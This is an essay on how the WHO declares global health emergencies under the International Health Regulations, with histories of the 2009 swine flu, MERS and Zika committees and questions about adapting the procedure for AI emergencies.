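# The WHO Emergency Committee and Its Emergency Declarations as a Model for Declaring AI Emergencies

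## How the WHO declares a global health emergency

It is an open question who should decide that an incident involving artificial intelligence (AI) has become an international emergency. Truby supposes in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* that the first signs might look like an ordinary outage. Public health has had a procedure for declaring its own emergencies since 2005. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) after hearing a committee of experts. Some writers on AI governance use this procedure as a model. How good a model it is depends on its details and on how Directors-General have used it since 2009.

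### The Regulations

The WHO's member states adopted the International Sanitary Regulations in 1951 to replace several earlier conventions, and renamed them the International Health Regulations (IHR) in 1969. By the 1980s the IHR covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a respiratory disease that spread between continents in 2003, was not on the list. In 2005 the member states rewrote the IHR to replace the list with a general duty to report any event that might become an international emergency, and to give the Director-General the authority to determine whether one existed.

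Once the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, adopts an IHR text, the text binds every member that does not reject it by a deadline, whereas an ordinary treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (19 September 2024) gave most states until 19 July 2025 to reject the most recent amendments or enter reservations. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. Eleven states rejected them, including Germany and the United States, and seven of them explained that their parliaments had to approve first. The older wording stays in force for a state that rejects an amendment. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) puts the number of countries bound by the Regulations at 196, and Palestine joined them in December 2025.

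The binding duties of these States Parties mostly concern information and preparation. A state must be able to detect outbreaks, must report serious ones quickly, and must answer when the WHO asks about a rumour. The WHO's advice during an emergency is not legally binding.

### Three tests

Article 1 defines a PHEIC with three tests, and *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* divides the definition the same way. The event must be extraordinary, must pose a risk to public health in other states through the spread of disease across borders, and must "potentially require a coordinated international response".

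The Regulations do not define "extraordinary" or set a threshold of cases or deaths. A handful of infections with an unknown virus might qualify when a hundred thousand cases of seasonal influenza would not. The test of spread requires only a risk, which Article 1 defines as a likelihood of harm to the health of populations, so the Director-General need not wait for a disease to cross a border. "Disease" covers any illness or medical condition that could do people significant harm, whatever its origin, including those caused by chemical accidents and releases of radiation. The coordination test is the easiest to meet because an event need only "potentially" require a joint response, and almost any serious outbreak near a border might do so. Read literally, the definition would fit many more events than Directors-General have ever declared, so much depends on judgement.

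In May 2026 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, applied the tests to an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda, caused by the rare Bundibugyo virus. He wrote in the WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) that the DRC's Ituri Province had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases. But those eight came from the first 13 samples, which suggested a far larger outbreak, and the virus had no approved vaccine or treatment. These facts were among his reasons for finding the event extraordinary. The test of international spread was easier to meet, because two people who had travelled from the DRC had already tested positive in Kampala, the Ugandan capital. He wrote that international coordination was needed to find out how large the outbreak was and to scale up the response.

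### From a first report to a determination

The procedure starts when a state learns of an urgent event on its territory. The state should assess the event within 48 hours, using four questions in Annex 2 of the Regulations: whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, a single case is enough to require notification.

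Governments have reason to keep quiet about an outbreak, since the news can hurt trade and tourism. The WHO may therefore also use reports from other sources, such as the press or a neighbouring government. It must first ask the affected state to verify them, and the state then has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the state declines the WHO's help in assessing the event, and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states. (Before the 2024 amendments, the wording was "may" rather than "should".) The WHO ordinarily may not make public the information a state has notified to it, but determining that a PHEIC exists is one of the grounds for lifting this restriction.

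If the Director-General believes that a PHEIC is occurring, Article 12 requires a consultation with the state or states concerned. If they agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee what to recommend. If they have not reached a consensus within 48 hours, the full committee procedure in Article 49 is also used to consider whether there is an emergency. The affected state has no veto on either path, and it cannot have the committee's meeting postponed to prepare its case. For years the distinction between the two paths hardly mattered, because every Director-General convened a committee before declaring an emergency. In May 2026, Tedros declared one without first convening a committee, for the first time in the WHO's history according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat*.

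Under Article 48, the Director-General forms a separate Emergency Committee for each event, choosing members mostly from a roster of experts to which each State Party can name one person. The members must have the expertise that the event calls for, with due regard to geographical balance, and at least one should be an expert nominated by the affected state. The Director-General sends them an agenda, the relevant information and any draft recommendations, and the affected state presents its views. The members, who may meet by video, elect a chair, deliberate and write a brief report. The IHR provide for majority voting and a right to publish dissenting opinions in the Review Committee, which advises on amendments to the IHR. Articles 48 and 49 contain no such rules for the Emergency Committee, so it is unclear how a Director-General should interpret a split among its members.

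The committee's report is advice. The Director-General then makes the determination alone, after considering five things that Article 12(4) lists:

- information from the affected state;
- the Annex 2 questionnaire;
- the committee's advice;
- scientific principles and the available evidence;
- an assessment of the risks to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic.

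Article 12 does not assign weights to the factors it lists. The mention of traffic is particularly hard to interpret because it could count for or against a declaration. An outbreak that is already disrupting trade looks more serious, but the fear that a declaration will provoke border closures is a reason to hold back. Article 12 does not specify which of these the drafters had in mind. After determining that an event is a PHEIC, the Director-General must also decide whether it is a pandemic emergency, the higher alarm level that the 2024 amendments added.

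The committee has no formal power over the outcome, but a Director-General has gone against its advice only once, over mpox in 2022. That record makes the committee look more like a decision-maker than it is, and news reports sometimes describe it as one. When the WHO extended its polio emergency in August 2026, The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic* attributed the decision to the committee.

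### What follows from a declaration

Once there is a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations. ASIL Insights (2024), a series from the American Society of International Law, points out that these cannot be issued without a PHEIC. (Standing recommendations, which address continuing risks, go through the Review Committee and do not require an emergency.) Article 18 lists what the WHO can recommend, ranging from no specific measures or a review of travellers' recent movements, through medical examinations, proof of vaccination, contact tracing and quarantine, to refusal of entry. When choosing among these, the Director-General must consider the committee's advice, the views of the states directly concerned and the evidence. Article 17 also requires the Director-General to consider measures that are no more restrictive of trade and travel, and no more intrusive to people,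 than reasonable alternatives that would protect health equally well.

Article 1 describes temporary recommendations as "non-binding advice", so a state does not break the Regulations merely by doing less than the WHO recommends. If a state wants to do more, for instance by closing its border, Article 43 requires it to base the extra measures on scientific principles and on the available evidence or, failing that, the available information. It also may not restrict traffic more than reasonable alternatives would. If the measures turn away travellers or goods, or delay them for more than 24 hours, the state must tell the WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. The WHO can then ask it to reconsider.

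The WHO can do little more than that. The Regulations contain no fines or sanctions, and disputes between states go to binding arbitration only if the states have agreed to it. The 2024 amendments created a committee of all States Parties to oversee implementation, but its mandate is "facilitative and consultative in nature only". The Director-General holds a declaratory power, meaning the authority to state officially that an emergency exists but not to compel anyone to act on it. The firmest duties that a declaration triggers fall on the WHO. Since September 2025, for example, it has had to assess which vaccines, treatments and other health products an emergency requires and to work to remove barriers to obtaining them. States undertake to help on request, as far as their own laws and resources allow.

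Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The first set for Bundibugyo Ebola is dated 22 May 2026 (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). A second followed on 24 August (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026), and a third on 25 November, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). Before each new set, the committee met again and the Director-General determined that the emergency continued.

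Under Article 15, temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the emergency is determined, which gives them about two years at most. On its face, this wording does not permit the polio recommendations, which have run for twelve years. The Director-General declared the polio emergency on 5 May 2014, and the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* records that the Director-General extended the recommendations after the committee's 45th meeting, in May 2026.

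The emergency itself has no expiry date. It ends when the Director-General, after consulting the affected states and the committee, decides that the event no longer meets the definition. An affected state can propose ending the emergency and argue for it before the committee.

### The declarations from 2009 to 2026

Directors-General have used the power nine times.

| Event | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
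| H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 |
| International spread of poliovirus | 5 May 2014 | In force |
| Ebola in West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 |
| Zika virus and associated neurological disorders | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 |
| Ebola in the DRC | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox, worldwide outbreak | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 |
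| Mpox, upsurge in Africa | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 |
| Bundibugyo Ebola in the DRC and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | In force |

The polio extension that the WHO announced on 25 August 2026 was for three months. TravelHealthPro's *Polio*, a British travel advice page, dates the committee's next meeting to 30 September. The Director-General confirmed on 18 November that the Ebola emergency continued, according to the WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). There is no sign of a new declaration between May and the start of December 2026.

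These emergencies have varied widely in length. Zika and the first mpox emergency each lasted less than ten months, COVID-19 lasted more than three years, and the polio emergency has lasted longer than any other in the table. Viruses caused all nine, although the definition also covers chemical and radiological hazards. No Director-General has yet declared an emergency over an industrial accident or a failure of technology. The record can therefore show how experts and officials behave under pressure, but it offers no precedent for an emergency that began inside a company's computers.

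### Five questions for an AI version

Anyone who wants to copy this arrangement for AI has to answer five questions.

1. Who decides? A single elected official can act fast (17 May 2026 was a Sunday). A council of governments would probably be slower, though its members might feel more bound by the result.
2. On whose advice? Expertise on infectious disease is spread across universities, hospitals and ministries. Much of what there is to know about the most advanced AI systems sits with the companies that build them, and those companies would have a stake in the answer.
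3. At what threshold? The international spread of disease has no obvious counterpart for software that people in most countries can use from the day of its release.
4. In how many levels? The WHO managed with one until September 2025 and now has two.
5. With what effect? A declaration could remain advice, as it does in health, or it could oblige a government or a company to do something, such as hand over information or switch a system off.

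## Swine flu, 2009: a secret committee and its conflicts of interest

Margaret Chan was the first Director-General to use the power. In April 2009 a new strain of H1N1 influenza was spreading in Mexico and the United States, and newspapers called it swine flu because it carried genes from pig influenza viruses. Chan convened an Emergency Committee of 15 members and one adviser, which met by teleconference on 25 April. According to the WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), officials from both countries told the members that the virus spread between people easily enough to cause outbreaks, not just scattered cases. The members agreed that this was a PHEIC, and Chan declared one later that day.

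At first she recommended only that countries look out for unusual outbreaks of flu-like illness and severe pneumonia. On 27 April she added that they should not close their borders or restrict travel. In a later survey of 56 countries, two reported refusing entry to people from affected countries, and six reported restricting imports of animals or goods. Several governments banned pork from North America, although international organisations had assured them that pork did not spread the infection. States that went beyond the WHO's advice were required to report this and give reasons without being asked, but none did.

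### The six phases and the vaccine contracts

Most of the later controversy concerned a second alarm that the WHO was operating at the same time. Since 1999 its guidance on preparing for influenza pandemics had included numbered phases to help governments decide when to activate their plans. The version in use in 2009 had six. These phases were not part of the IHR and applied only to influenza. They depended on how far a new virus had spread among people, regardless of its severity. In phase 4 the virus was causing outbreaks in a community, in phase 5 it was spreading between people in two countries of one WHO region, and in phase 6, defined as a pandemic, it had also established itself in a second region.

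On 25 April the committee advised Chan to stay at phase 3. Two days later it advised phase 4 and said nobody could now contain the virus. Chan moved to phase 5 on 29 April after consulting only the committee's chair, vice-chair and rapporteur. The move to phase 6 took another six weeks. At the World Health Assembly in May, several governments pleaded with the WHO not to declare phase 6 without good evidence of sustained spread in other countries. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 laboratory-confirmed cases, and on 11 June the committee unanimously advised phase 6. When Chan announced phase 6, she said she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity, at least in its early days.

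Phase 6 imposed no new duties under the IHR, but several European governments had tied vaccine purchases to it. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010) explains that they had signed "sleeping contracts" with manufacturers, which would take effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. Some were signed in 2006 and 2007, after a scare over avian influenza. This was sensible, because manufacturers could not supply everyone at once, and a country that waited for a pandemic before negotiating might be among the last to receive vaccine. But the contracts also meant that a technical judgement about the spread of a virus would commit large sums of public money, and that the companies receiving it had an interest in what the WHO's advisers concluded.

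The disease then turned out milder than many experts had feared. France had ordered 94 million doses. It cancelled 50 million and sold some of the rest abroad, but by March 2010 only 5.7 million people in France had been vaccinated. The government was left with 25 million doses close to their expiry date and a bill of €365 million. Poland bought none of the vaccine on the terms offered, because the manufacturers wanted the government to accept full responsibility for side effects and were asking up to two or three times the price of seasonal vaccine. The investment bank JP Morgan estimated the industry's profits from H1N1 vaccines at $7 billion to $10 billion.

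Some of the waste had causes other than the WHO's decision. Governments had planned for two doses per person, and trials later showed that one was usually enough. The first vaccine arrived about five months after production started, and by the time supplies were plentiful, the public in some countries had lost interest.

### What the critics found

From July 2009, the press carried allegations that the WHO had hurried to declare phase 6 for the benefit of drug companies. The allegations were hard to answer because the WHO would not name the committee's members, apart from its chair, the Australian virologist John Mackenzie. A spokesman said that the WHO wanted to protect the committee from outside influences. The WHO also normally withheld the names of expert advisers until they had finished their work. Many panels finished in a single day, but this committee's work lasted more than 15 months.

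The most detailed criticism came from a joint investigation by the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) looked mainly at the experts who had written the WHO's earlier guidance on pandemics. In 2004 the WHO had advised countries considering the use of antiviral drugs in a pandemic to stockpile them in advance. Fred Hayden, who wrote that advice, confirmed that Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. The experts who wrote two other annexes had also had ties to makers of influenza drugs. Some of these experts had declared their ties in medical journals, and those who replied to the journalists said that the WHO required declaration forms from everyone at its meetings. The WHO had nevertheless published the guidance without mentioning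 any such interests, and it refused to release the forms when the journalists asked for them.

Cohen and Carter found much less about the committee itself. They identified three members besides the chair. One, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from the vaccine manufacturer GlaxoSmithKline during 2009. The other two had no personal conflicts, although one worked for a British public institute that tests vaccines and deals closely with the industry. The findings as a whole are evidence that the WHO handled conflicts of interest badly over a decade, but they do not show that companies bought anyone's advice in 2009. Cohen and Carter left open whether the companies had supporters on the committee.

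The secrecy harmed members of another WHO committee. SAGE, the WHO's standing committee on vaccines, published its members' names and summaries of their interests. Its chair at the time, David Salisbury, said that journalists had therefore blamed SAGE for decisions on the pandemic phases in which it had no part, and that some had personally abused its members. If advisers needed anonymity to protect them from industry, it is unclear why SAGE could do without it.

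The second inquiry was political and came from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The Assembly is made up of members of national parliaments. In December 2009 a German member, Wolfgang Wodarg, tabled a motion titled "Faked pandemics", and the Assembly's health committee appointed Paul Flynn, a British MP, to investigate. Flynn did not establish that companies had influenced the WHO. His main charge was that nobody outside the WHO could check, because it refused to release its advisers' names and declarations of interest, leaving journalists as the only source of information.

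Flynn also accused the WHO of changing its definition of a pandemic. Until early May 2009, one of its web pages had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The WHO then revised the page to say that they could be mild or severe. It replied to the accusation that its official definition had always been based on spread alone and that the old wording was a mistake. That may well be right, but the WHO made the correction without notice, during an outbreak in which the main dispute was over how severe the disease was.

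The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted the resolution *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) on 24 June. Sixty of the 62 members who voted supported it, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010). The draft in Flynn's report had called on health authorities to publish all their experts' declarations of interest and to exclude anyone with a conflict from sensitive decisions.

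The second of these demands is harder to meet than the first. Karl Nicholson, one of the experts Cohen and Carter questioned, argued that companies and people with ties to them hold some of the most relevant knowledge, so banning them would leave the WHO less well informed (a problem any panel on advanced AI would share). Barbara Mintzes, a researcher on drug promotion, suggested that the WHO consult such people but keep them off the committees that make decisions.

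### The WHO's defence and the 2011 review

Chan rejected the accusations. "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making," she wrote in a letter quoted in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010). Keiji Fukuda, her adviser on influenza, told Flynn's inquiry that officials had to act under great uncertainty, and that a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine was better than a severe one with too little.

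The early evidence partly supports this defence. Of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico by the start of June 2009, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. Many of the patients were young. Governments had to order vaccine months before anyone could know whether such figures were typical.

The IHR Review Committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, then carried out a full examination. It was not fully independent at first, because Mackenzie was a member and would have been reviewing his own committee's work. He resigned before the review ended and gave evidence as a witness.

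The WHO Review Committee "found no evidence of malfeasance". It had free access to the WHO's internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives, but found no attempt by commercial interests to influence a decision. It also concluded that the WHO had delayed phase 6 until the evidence of spread was undeniable. Some members of the Emergency Committee complained to the reviewers that the delay had been too long, and none of those who replied thought the announcement premature. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that advisers rushed the decision to trigger contracts. But only eight of the 15 members and the adviser answered the reviewers' questions, and the reviewers had no power to make a company open its files.

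The reviewers were much more critical of how the WHO had run the committee. Five members and the adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, but the WHO judged that none was serious enough to exclude anyone. It did not publish the names or the potential conflicts until 10 August 2010, when the emergency ended. The reviewers thought it should have disclosed the names at the outset, because the secrecy had encouraged the suspicions it was supposed to prevent. They also faulted Chan for consulting only three of the members before phase 5, and the WHO for taking almost five months to respond publicly to the first allegations.

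The reviewers therefore recommended that the WHO announce the names, backgrounds and relevant relationships of proposed members, and let the public comment during a probationary period when the members could already be working. They said it should also set clear standards for disqualifying people, explain any exceptions, appoint an ethics officer and invite every member to all major deliberations. They also recommended reducing the number of pandemic phases and developing a way to measure severity. The WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response* records that the World Health Assembly urged member states to support all 15 of the review's recommendations.

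### How the WHO chooses members now

The Director-General chooses members from an expert roster, which had about 160 names in 2010, and no outside body has to approve the choice. According to the WHO (2023), members can also come from its other expert panels, and they include an expert nominated by the affected state. The specialities on the 2009 committee ranged from virology and drug resistance to airports and shipping, and the reviewers thought that an expert on communicating risk would also have been useful.

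In 2009 the WHO instructed members to serve as international experts and not as representatives of their governments. But a government is likely to nominate someone it trusts, and it may not want a declaration. The Regulations allow this bias in return for the nominee's local knowledge. One nominee among about 15 members has limited influence, and the others know which government made the nomination.

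The WHO now assesses conflicts of interest for each meeting, which matters because a committee may sit for years while its members take on new work. It also no longer keeps their names secret. Jee (2020) wrote *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* openly as a member of that committee in March 2020, while it was still sitting.

After each meeting, the WHO publishes a statement with the committee's advice and the Director-General's decision. It does not publish transcripts, individual votes or dissenting opinions, and outsiders usually do not learn whether the members disagreed. The 2022 mpox decision was an exception, because the Director-General disclosed how the members had split.

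The 2024 amendments changed this only a little. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*, a briefing for the US Congress, explains that the amended Article 49 also requires the Director-General to share with all States Parties the committee's composition and the evidence for declaring or ending an emergency. Disclosing the names is now a legal requirement, so a future Director-General could not simply return to the practice of 2009. Sharing the evidence may prove more useful, since it lets other governments test the reasoning. Neither change requires anyone to reveal a vote or a dissent.

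### Should the deliberations be public?

In *Transparency in IHR emergency committee decision making* (2019), Mark Eccleston-Turner and Adam Kamradt-Scott, who study the law and politics of global health, argued that the WHO should go further and open the committee's reasoning to outside scrutiny. They wrote after the committee on Ebola in the DRC had repeatedly advised against a declaration. Its public explanations relied partly on whether a declaration would do any good, which is not one of the three tests in Article 1. If members weigh matters outside the legal definition, nobody can hold them to that definition without knowing what they discussed.

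They have good grounds, because in the first decade the published statements often failed to specify which of the three tests an event had met, and committees interpreted the same test differently from one outbreak to the next. This is more serious because the Director-General usually follows the committee's advice, so the reasons that matter most come from people who do not have to defend them in public. *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (Heath, 2016) traced the difficulty to the design of the system, in which scientists owe their authority to expert knowledge but an emergency also requires political decisions. Some members of the 2009 committee had felt this too and suggested separate groups of scientific and policy advisers. Heath's proposals include "epistemic openness" and "forced dissent".

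The counterargument is that people speak more freely in private. Mackenzie, who had also advised the WHO during SARS, told the reviewers that drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and governments all put pressure on experts in an outbreak. He wanted even the members' names kept secret, as did three of the other eight people who answered the reviewers' questions. The remaining five preferred disclosure. The reviewers wanted the names published but the discussions kept confidential, so that the Director-General would get candid advice. They thought this confidentiality made openness about appointments even more important.

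Their position on names has held up well. Publishing names exposes members to lobbying, but it also lets outsiders spot conflicts of interest that the WHO has missed, and committees have kept meeting since the WHO gave up anonymity. The case for closed discussions is stronger than the case for anonymity. Many members work for governments or public institutes, and might hesitate to call for a declaration against a neighbouring country if their employer could read the transcript. An affected state might also tell the committee less if the discussions were public.

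But members can speak candidly as long as nobody can trace an opinion to the person who gave it. The WHO could publish how many members were on each side, and their reasons under each of the three tests, without saying who held which view. Review Committee members already have the right to publish their dissents, though they work over months rather than in the first days of an outbreak. Readers might still guess who had dissented in a group of 15 named specialists, and a government reluctant to act could use the minority's view as an excuse. However, governments deciding how much to spend on a response would know whether the experts had been nearly unanimous or almost evenly divided.

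## MERS and Zika, 2013–2016: deciding on uncertain evidence

Over the next few years Chan had to decide whether to declare emergencies over two viruses that scientists understood much less well than influenza. She never declared one over Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which killed more than a third of patients with confirmed infections. She did declare one over Zika, on the day its committee first met, even though the virus usually caused a mild fever and a rash at most. Much of the difference came from how the two committees treated gaps in the evidence.

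### Ten meetings on MERS

People catch MERS from dromedary camels or, mostly in hospitals, from other patients. Doctors identified the virus, a coronavirus like the one that causes SARS, in 2012. There is still no vaccine or specific treatment. By 29 September 2026, health authorities had reported 2,649 cases and 960 deaths worldwide, a fatality rate of about 36%, according to Contagion Live's *WHO Reports 2 MERS Cases in Qatar, First Since 2022* (2026). The true rate is probably lower, because people with mild infections often go untested. The WHO's regional office for the Eastern Mediterranean (WHO EMRO, 2026) reports that more than four in five of the cases were in Saudi Arabia.

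The committee first met on 9 July 2013. Its members wanted more information, so they met again eight days later and agreed unanimously that MERS was not a PHEIC. Chan accepted their view that the situation was still "serious and of great concern" (WHO, 2013). She convened them again in September, shortly before the Hajj, the yearly pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO EMRO's *Third meeting of the IHR emergency committee* (2013) records that they received information about the pilgrimage and again concluded that MERS was not a PHEIC.

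Cases in Saudi Arabia then rose sharply, from 162 in 2013 to 662 in 2014. Thirteen affected states joined the first part of the committee's fifth meeting, a call held on 13 May 2014. The Australian Medical Association's *MERS virus causes increasing concern* (2014) put the worldwide count two days later at 572 cases and 173 deaths. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *MERS-CoV* (2014) reprints the committee's statement, in which members said that their concern had "significantly increased". But they found no evidence of sustained human-to-human transmission and advised against a declaration. The virus did pass between people, especially in hospitals, but those chains of infection died out, and new ones started with infections from camels.

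That was a good reason to think that a MERS pandemic was not imminent, but a weaker reason not to declare an emergency under Article 1, which requires only a risk of spread to other countries. Travellers had already carried MERS to Europe, South-East Asia and the United States. Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, told the Science Media Centre that not declaring was "a very sensible decision". He also asked why so many basic questions about the virus remained unanswered after more than 20 months.

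### South Korea and the last two meetings

In 2015 South Korea had the largest MERS outbreak outside the Arabian Peninsula. It reported 186 laboratory-confirmed cases and 38 deaths (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020, *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*). About half of the infections (91) occurred at one hospital, Samsung Medical Center in Seoul.

The committee discussed the outbreak at its ninth meeting, on 16 June. A joint mission of South Korean and WHO experts had identified five main causes:

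- health workers and the public knew little about MERS;
- hospitals had weak infection control;
- patients spent long periods close together in crowded emergency rooms and shared wards;
- people sought care at several hospitals;
- relatives and other visitors stayed with patients in their rooms.

The members called the outbreak "a wakeup call", but again advised against a declaration. They gave several reasons (WHO, 2015). Genetic sequencing had shown no significant change in the virus, and there was no evidence of sustained spread outside health facilities. New cases had declined as the authorities traced and quarantined more contacts. The members also noted that South Korea, after a slow start, was acting strongly to control the outbreak. The quality of a country's response is not one of the three tests in Article 1, though it affects whether the event might need a coordinated international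 response.

This reasoning was harder to apply to Saudi Arabia. The tenth and last meeting took place on 2 September 2015, during another large hospital outbreak in Riyadh and a few weeks before the Hajj. The members again advised against a declaration while expressing "a heightened sense of concern". According to the *WHO Statement On The 10th Meeting Of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2015), they complained that countries had not fully followed their advice. Some asymptomatic infections were not being reported as required, and affected countries were slow to share research. The statement did not name the countries responsible, but *Panel says no MERS emergency amid rising concerns*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, identified Saudi Arabia as the main target of the criticism.

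The case for a declaration was stronger at this meeting than at any of the other nine. The committee had found that existing efforts were not enough and that states were neglecting its advice. A declaration would have let Chan issue temporary recommendations, which would have carried more weight than technical advice. WHO's *MERS-CoV IHR Emergency Committee* lists members who were health officials from Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Oman, all of which had reported cases. There is no evidence that these members swayed the others, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

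CIDRAP's director, Michael Osterholm, warned at the time that there would be more outbreaks like the one in Seoul as long as camels kept infecting people. That has not happened on the same scale. Saudi Arabia recorded 453 cases in 2015, 59 in 2020 and no more than 18 in any full year since, though some of the decline may reflect less testing. In 2026 two men in Qatar caught MERS after working with camels, and all 99 of their traced contacts tested negative. MERS did not become the global epidemic people had feared, but this does not prove that the committee was right in 2015, since it had to act on the risk without knowing the outcome.

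### Zika: an emergency about an unexplained cluster

Scientists discovered the Zika virus in Uganda in 1947. Mosquitoes spread it, and about four in five infected people have no symptoms. By 30 January 2016, 25 countries and territories in the Americas had reported confirmed cases, according to *Inter-agency Zika coordination meeting* (2016), a note from the IASC, which coordinates humanitarian agencies. The WHO estimated that the region could have three to four million infections over the following 12 months.

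On 1 February, Chan declared an emergency over clusters of neurological disorders, not over the spread of Zika itself. Doctors in Brazil had reported a steep rise in microcephaly, a condition in which babies are born with abnormally small heads, often with brain damage. Cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, had also increased. The WHO (2016) described these clusters only as "temporally associated" with Zika, meaning that they had occurred around the same time as outbreaks of the virus. Chan said that a causal link between infection in pregnancy and microcephaly was "strongly suspected, though not scientifically proven" (Xinhua, *WHO declares ZIKA virus world health emergency*).

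David Heymann, the epidemiologist who chaired the committee, and his fellow members later explained that they had advised a declaration because of what was unknown about the clusters, not because of Zika infection itself, which as they then understood it was mild and rarely fatal. Officials from Brazil, El Salvador, France and the United States gave evidence, along with specialists in mosquito-borne viruses. The members found data from French Polynesia particularly convincing. Investigators had looked back at an earlier Zika outbreak there and found that neurological disorders had also increased. A similar pattern so far from Brazil made a purely local cause there less likely. In an initial poll, all the members agreed that there was a PHEIC.

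The committee then discovered that countries were counting microcephaly cases without a standard definition, so some of the apparent rise might have come from differences in measurement. It therefore recommended first that surveillance be standardised and increased in areas with Zika. Second, it recommended investigating whether the virus or something else was responsible, since rubella and exposure to toxic chemicals can also harm a fetus. The members expected useful surveillance data within months but knew that establishing the cause would take much longer. In the meantime, they recommended controlling mosquitoes and giving pregnant women better information. Mosquito control would be worthwhile even if Zika proved harmless to fetuses, because the same mosquitoes spread dengue and chikungunya.

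The committee members wrote that Chan had declared the 2014 Ebola emergency because of what decades of research had shown about Ebola, but declared the Zika emergency because of what scientists did not yet know.

The evidence soon became much stronger. Researchers found the virus in the brain tissue of affected fetuses, and the timing of the mothers' infections was consistent with the damage. In April 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded that Zika infection in pregnancy causes microcephaly and other severe brain defects.

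Chan ended the emergency on 18 November, after the committee's fifth meeting, though Zika had not gone away. The committee considered that research had now demonstrated the link to microcephaly, and that the disease needed a long-term programme instead of emergency measures. This was consistent with the original reasoning, because the clusters were no longer unexplained. It was also odd, because a virus known to damage fetuses is more alarming than one only suspected of it. Some experts feared that funding and attention would fade once the emergency was over.

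### How consistently committees apply the tests

Uncertainty counted in favour of declaring an emergency for Zika, but for MERS it led to calls for more research and further meetings. To find out whether such differences were part of a wider pattern, Mullen and colleagues reviewed the statements from 66 committee meetings on nine events, from swine flu in 2009 to the first two meetings on COVID-19. They looked in each statement for the three tests in Article 1 and for other recurring reasons, such as gaps in knowledge or an approaching mass gathering.

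Their findings bear out the complaint that the statements were vague and inconsistent. Insufficient knowledge helped to make swine flu and Zika "extraordinary", but no committee statement applied the word to MERS, a new virus with many unknowns. The first Zika statement contained no explicit finding on international spread or on the need for a coordinated response. In 2016 the committee on yellow fever, by contrast, acknowledged a risk of international spread and a need for more international support, and still advised against a declaration. (Three refusals over Ebola in the DRC later raised the same problem.)

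In September 2015 the MERS committee warned that many Hajj pilgrims would return to countries with weak surveillance and health systems. This makes another of Mullen and colleagues' examples less convincing. They write that the Hajj was a reason for continuing the polio emergency, but that the MERS committee did not treat it as adding to the risk of spread.

The researchers also left out press conferences because they thought a formal statement should be complete by itself. This makes some decisions look less reasoned than they were. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, where Heymann was a professor, reported that the Zika committee had found all three tests satisfied. But there may also have been real confusion about the tests. Heymann and his colleagues recalled that a WHO lawyer had given them three criteria at the start of the meeting. Unlike Article 1, these included no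 separate test of whether the event was extraordinary. Instead, the committee was to consider whether the event was serious, unusual or unexpected enough to need a coordinated response, and whether it had implications beyond the affected country that could require immediate action.

Hemmat et al. (2025) extended the analysis to 101 statements on ten events, issued between April 2009 and November 2023. One of the three researchers read and coded every statement by hand, without a preset list of categories, and all three agreed on the themes. They too found that committees had applied the criteria inconsistently, but they also found that the statements had improved. The average length rose from 1,020 words before COVID-19 to 2,992 afterwards, and the later statements gave fuller reasons. A committee first discussed all three tests clearly in 2022, for mpox.

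This coding involves judgement, and the two teams sometimes disagree. Mullen and colleagues recorded that the 2009 swine flu committee found the event extraordinary, while Hemmat et al. found no explicit mention of this in the decision to declare. But the overall finding of inconsistency does not depend on any one statement, and both teams recommend a standard interpretation of the criteria. Mullen and colleagues also want legal experts on the committees, which had included no specialists in global health law.

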